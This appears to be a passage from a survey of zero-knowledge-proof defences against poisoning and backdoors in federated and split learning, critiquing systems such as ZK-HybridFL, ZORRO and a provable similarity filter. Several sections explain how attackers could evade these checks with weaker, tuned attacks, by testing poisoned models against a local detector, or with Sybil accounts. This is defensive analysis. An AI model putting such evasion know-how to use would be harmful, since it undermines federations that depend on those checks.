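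**Veri-CS-FL** relies on a trusted server with a small, clean dataset. In each round, the server trains its own copy of the shared model on this dataset and sends the result to the clients as a benchmark. Each client trains as usual, proves how similar its model is to the benchmark, and submits the proof with a hash of its model. Only the clients with the highest scores then upload their models, which saves bandwidth. Wang, Jin and colleagues assume that all clients train honestly and rely on a separate proof of training to enforce this. A client can train honestly on false data, so the server would have to use the similarity score to detect the poisoning.

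The score may not be sensitive enough for that, because it compares whole models that started from the same point. Suppose the shared model is (3, 4), the benchmark moves to (3.1, 4), and an attacker moves the same distance in the opposite direction, to (2.9, 4). The two changes have a similarity of −1, but the models have a similarity of 0.9995. The attacker might still rank last, but the differences between honest clients are just as small. Comparing only the changes would separate the clients more clearly.

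**ZK-HybridFL** uses similarity to catch clients that do no work. The client runs its old and new models on about 400 public examples, averages the values inside one layer, and proves that the similarity between the two averages is *at most* a set limit, such as 0.98. An update that damages the model also changes these values, so the limit does not stop it.

The argument for this limit has problems even against lazy clients. Taherpour and Wang try to show that the proof rejects a very small update by deriving that its similarity is below the limit, but updates below the limit pass. The committee also sets each new limit at the 95th percentile of the scores it accepted in the previous round. Those scores never exceed the previous limit, so the limit cannot rise, although honest updates change a model less as training nears its end.

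The size and similarity proofs raise the gas used by an update from about 61,000 to 124,000. Thirty such updates would use 3.7 million gas, almost two blocks with a limit of 2 million gas each, although Taherpour and Wang estimate that they would take up less than 5% of one block. The gas figures come from their own test network and probably do not apply to Ethereum, where Lee and colleagues measured 559,376 gas for a single simple proof.

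In simulations with 15 participants on MNIST, ZK-HybridFL's accuracy fell from 99% to 88% as the share of attackers rose from 5% to 30%, while the accuracy of two older blockchain systems fell to 50% and 30%. The attackers added noise to their updates and tried to get the ledger to accept each other's blocks. A check on the model's error can detect noise because it makes the model worse on ordinary inputs, but a backdoor avoids this loss of accuracy.

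### Proving that the server filtered correctly

In the protocol of Lesaignoux and colleagues, the server must prove that it ran the filter correctly. Each client scales its update to length 1, publishes commitments to every scaled parameter and to the original length, and sends the values themselves to the server. The server checks the scaling, adds the updates to get a reference direction $\bar w$, drops each update $w_i$ whose similarity to $\bar w$ is below a threshold $T$, and averages the rest. Anyone can check the proof, but it does not reveal which updates the server dropped, or how many.

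To avoid square roots and division, which are expensive to prove, the server shows that an accepted update satisfies

$$(\bar w \cdot w_i)^2 \ge T^2\,\|\bar w\|^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \bar w \cdot w_i \ge 0.$$

The second condition is necessary because squaring removes the sign, so a similarity of −0.95 would otherwise pass as 0.95. The need for simple operations is also why Lesaignoux and colleagues did not use a standard rule such as the median, which requires sorting every parameter.

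They tested six attacks on three datasets, with 10% to 40% of the clients malicious. The method assumes that no more than half are. The table shows the average loss of accuracy compared with plain averaging without an attack:

| Rule | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| FLAegis, their earlier method, which is impractical to prove | 1.8 |
| Provable similarity filter | 2.7 |
| Median of each parameter | 2.8 |
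| Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours | 4.1 |

The filter is therefore about as robust as a median, but it also prevents the server from secretly dropping an honest client or letting an accomplice through. Several other filters in the comparison did well against some attacks and failed badly against others.

In five of the six attacks, the attackers craft the update directly. In the sixth, they replace their labels with random ones, and the filter identified all of these attackers on the handwriting dataset. Random labels are probably an easy case, because they disturb everything the model has learned. Relabelling only the dog images, or adding a trigger to a few images, leaves most of the training unchanged, so the update should stay closer to those of other clients. The experiments do not include a backdoor attack, so the low average loss of accuracy is not evidence that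 the filter stops one.

The similarity score also ignores length. The server restores each accepted update to its original length before averaging, so a very long update in an acceptable direction would still have a large influence. A federation would need to combine the filter with a limit on update length.

At the scale of these tests, the proofs take minutes to produce and check, and hundreds of megabytes to store. Twenty clients with a million parameters each would publish 20 million commitments per round. That is far too much for a public blockchain, though a contract could store a hash of the data and leave the checking to auditors.

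### When honest data look like an attack

Suppose four adult hospitals each send the update (1, 0), and a children's hospital sends (0, 1) because its patients are different. The average is (0.8, 0.2). Each adult hospital's update has a similarity of 0.97 to the average, and the children's hospital's update has a similarity of 0.24. With a threshold of 0.9, the filter drops the children's hospital's update.

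A fifth hospital for adults could falsify its records so that it also arrives at (0, 1). Its update would be the same vector, so no test of the update alone could accept one hospital and reject the other. The hospitals differ in their patients, whose records the server is not allowed to see.

If the threshold stays the same, the children's hospital will probably fail again in later rounds, and the finished model will work poorly for children. The hospital may never find out why, because the protocol of Lesaignoux and colleagues hides the decisions even from the clients concerned. It does so because attackers could use the feedback to adjust their updates until they just pass.

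A moving threshold causes a different problem. A filter that drops every update with below-average similarity has to drop some clients even when all of them are honest and nearly identical. Lesaignoux and colleagues note that this could exclude up to half of the honest clients. They propose an additional test that checks for a clear gap between two groups and keeps everyone if there is none.

The average is also a fair reference only while most clients are honest. If three attackers send (0, 1) and two honest clients send (1, 0), the average is (0.4, 0.6). The attackers' updates then have a similarity of 0.83 to the average, and the honest clients' updates have 0.55, so the honest clients look like the outliers.

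An attacker who knows the filter's rule can choose a weaker attack that stays within the limits. Tighter limits force the attack to be weaker still but exclude more honest clients, and when attackers can change only labels, excluding those clients can do more harm than the attack. A proof of training improves the trade-off somewhat, because the attacker has to find data that produce an acceptable update instead of writing the update directly.

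### Clients that inspect their own models

ZORRO has clients search their own models for backdoors and prove that they did. It is designed for split learning, a method related to federated learning for devices that cannot train a whole network. The client keeps the first and last layers, and a server runs the large middle part. Clients train one after another and pass their layers to the next client. The server never sees those layers, so it cannot check them for backdoors.

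Each client receives several recent versions of the layers and is told which one seems most trustworthy. It trains that version further and adds the result to the list. It then splits the parameters of every version into low and high frequencies, much as image compression does with pixels. A detector checks these frequencies for traces of poisoning and gives each version a risk score. The client deletes the version with the highest score and proves to the server that it followed the whole procedure.

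Sheybani and colleagues argue that an attacker that runs the detector honestly will probably have to delete its own poisoned model, and that if it cheats, the proof will fail and the others will exclude it. They report that the defence reduces backdoor success rates to less than 6% and adds less than ten seconds for client layers with a million parameters. Their tests include attackers who know about the defence.

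These results support the claim that ZORRO resists the attacks tested. The abstract goes further and describes the proofs as attesting that the client's layers are benign. But a proof can show only that the client ran the detector and deleted the version with the worst score, so the protection depends on how well the detector recognises poison. The attacker also has the detector on its own machine and can test poisoned models against it before submitting one. Because the client always deletes one version, an honest client with unusual data can lose its work even when nobody is attacking.

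The proof would not suit a smart contract. It requires an exchange of messages, and only the verifier that took part can be sure of the result, so a contract would have to rely on that verifier's report. Sheybani and colleagues accept this in return for speed. Proving a self-inspection could also work in federated learning with secure aggregation, where the server cannot inspect individual updates either. It would need a detector that works on those updates and a proof that others can check.

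### Validated samples for honest clients

*Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs* (Alaa, González Ferreiro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler protection against poisoned data: giving the honest participants a small set of common, validated training samples that the attackers do not know about. The paper states in a single sentence that this protects against clients that manipulate their input data.

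The rest of the paper does not support this. Its proof covers the equation

$$W' = W + K \cdot U,$$

where the old parameters $W$, the new parameters $W'$ and the client's weight $K$ are public, and the client's contribution $U$ is secret. With a single client, any $W'$ within the permitted number range satisfies the equation, because the client can set $U = (W' - W)/K$. To move a parameter from 0.4 to 5 with a weight of 1, it uses 4.6. The proof does not cover how the client obtained $U$, and it has no connection to the validated samples. The experiments of Alaa and colleagues measure only running times.

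Honest clients could train on the samples, and the samples' correct labels would partly counteract false ones, but only for similar inputs. Honest clients could also test the shared model on the samples, but they would find a backdoor only if the samples happened to contain the trigger. In either case, the organiser would have to know in advance which clients are honest.

### Votes, deposits and extra accounts

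In some blockchain systems, participants vote on one another's updates, but what they check differs. In Fu and colleagues' system, they check an accuracy proof, so all honest voters reach the same result. Taherpour and Wang describe an older system, Blade-FL, in which participants measure each submitted model's error on a public dataset. In ZK-HybridFL, a participant that adds a block chooses a few earlier blocks with valid proofs and low errors, and this counts as a vote for them, weighted by the participant's stake. If someone disputes a block, a committee decides whether to remove it, which requires a majority of more than two-thirds.

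Fu and colleagues claim security when up to a third of the clients are malicious. ZK-HybridFL requires that attackers make up less than a third of the committee and also limits their combined stake. These limits are meant to prevent dishonest voters from approving an invalid proof or rejecting a valid one. They do not help against a backdoor, because the proof is valid and the model does well on the voters' own data, so honest voters will approve it too.

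Deposits have the same weakness here as in a dispute over training, because no voter will object to a model that seems to work.

Voting also makes extra accounts valuable. Suppose 100 honest clients each have one vote and a proof needs the approval of two-thirds of all clients. An attacker who opens 51 accounts can block every proof, because the honest clients hold 100 of 151 votes, just under two-thirds. With 200 accounts, the attacker can approve anything without an honest vote. Using many accounts in this way is called a Sybil attack, and it also undermines the other checks. A size limit caps the influence of each account, so ten accounts have ten times the influence of one. A similarity filter compares every client with an average that the attacker's accounts can dominate.

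Counting votes by stake removes the advantage of splitting tokens across accounts, because someone with 1,000 tokens has the same voting power with one account as with ten. But ZK-HybridFL also uses stake to weight the models in the average. A client that holds 30% of the contributors' tokens in a round therefore gets 30% of the weight in the new model, whatever the size or quality of its dataset. An attacker with enough money could buy that influence.

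Rizzini and colleagues found that none of the 13 systems they surveyed fully solves the problem of Sybil attacks under open enrolment. They recommend combining aggregation rules that limit outliers with stakes or quotas, attested identities, or agreements between known organisations. Lesaignoux and colleagues mention a type of group signature that keeps members anonymous but reveals when one submits twice in a round. A group manager has to decide who receives a signing key, which is straightforward for ten hospitals that already know one another. In a federation open to any phone, the manager would need a way to recognise that ten applicants are the same person, since each key allows one valid submission per round.
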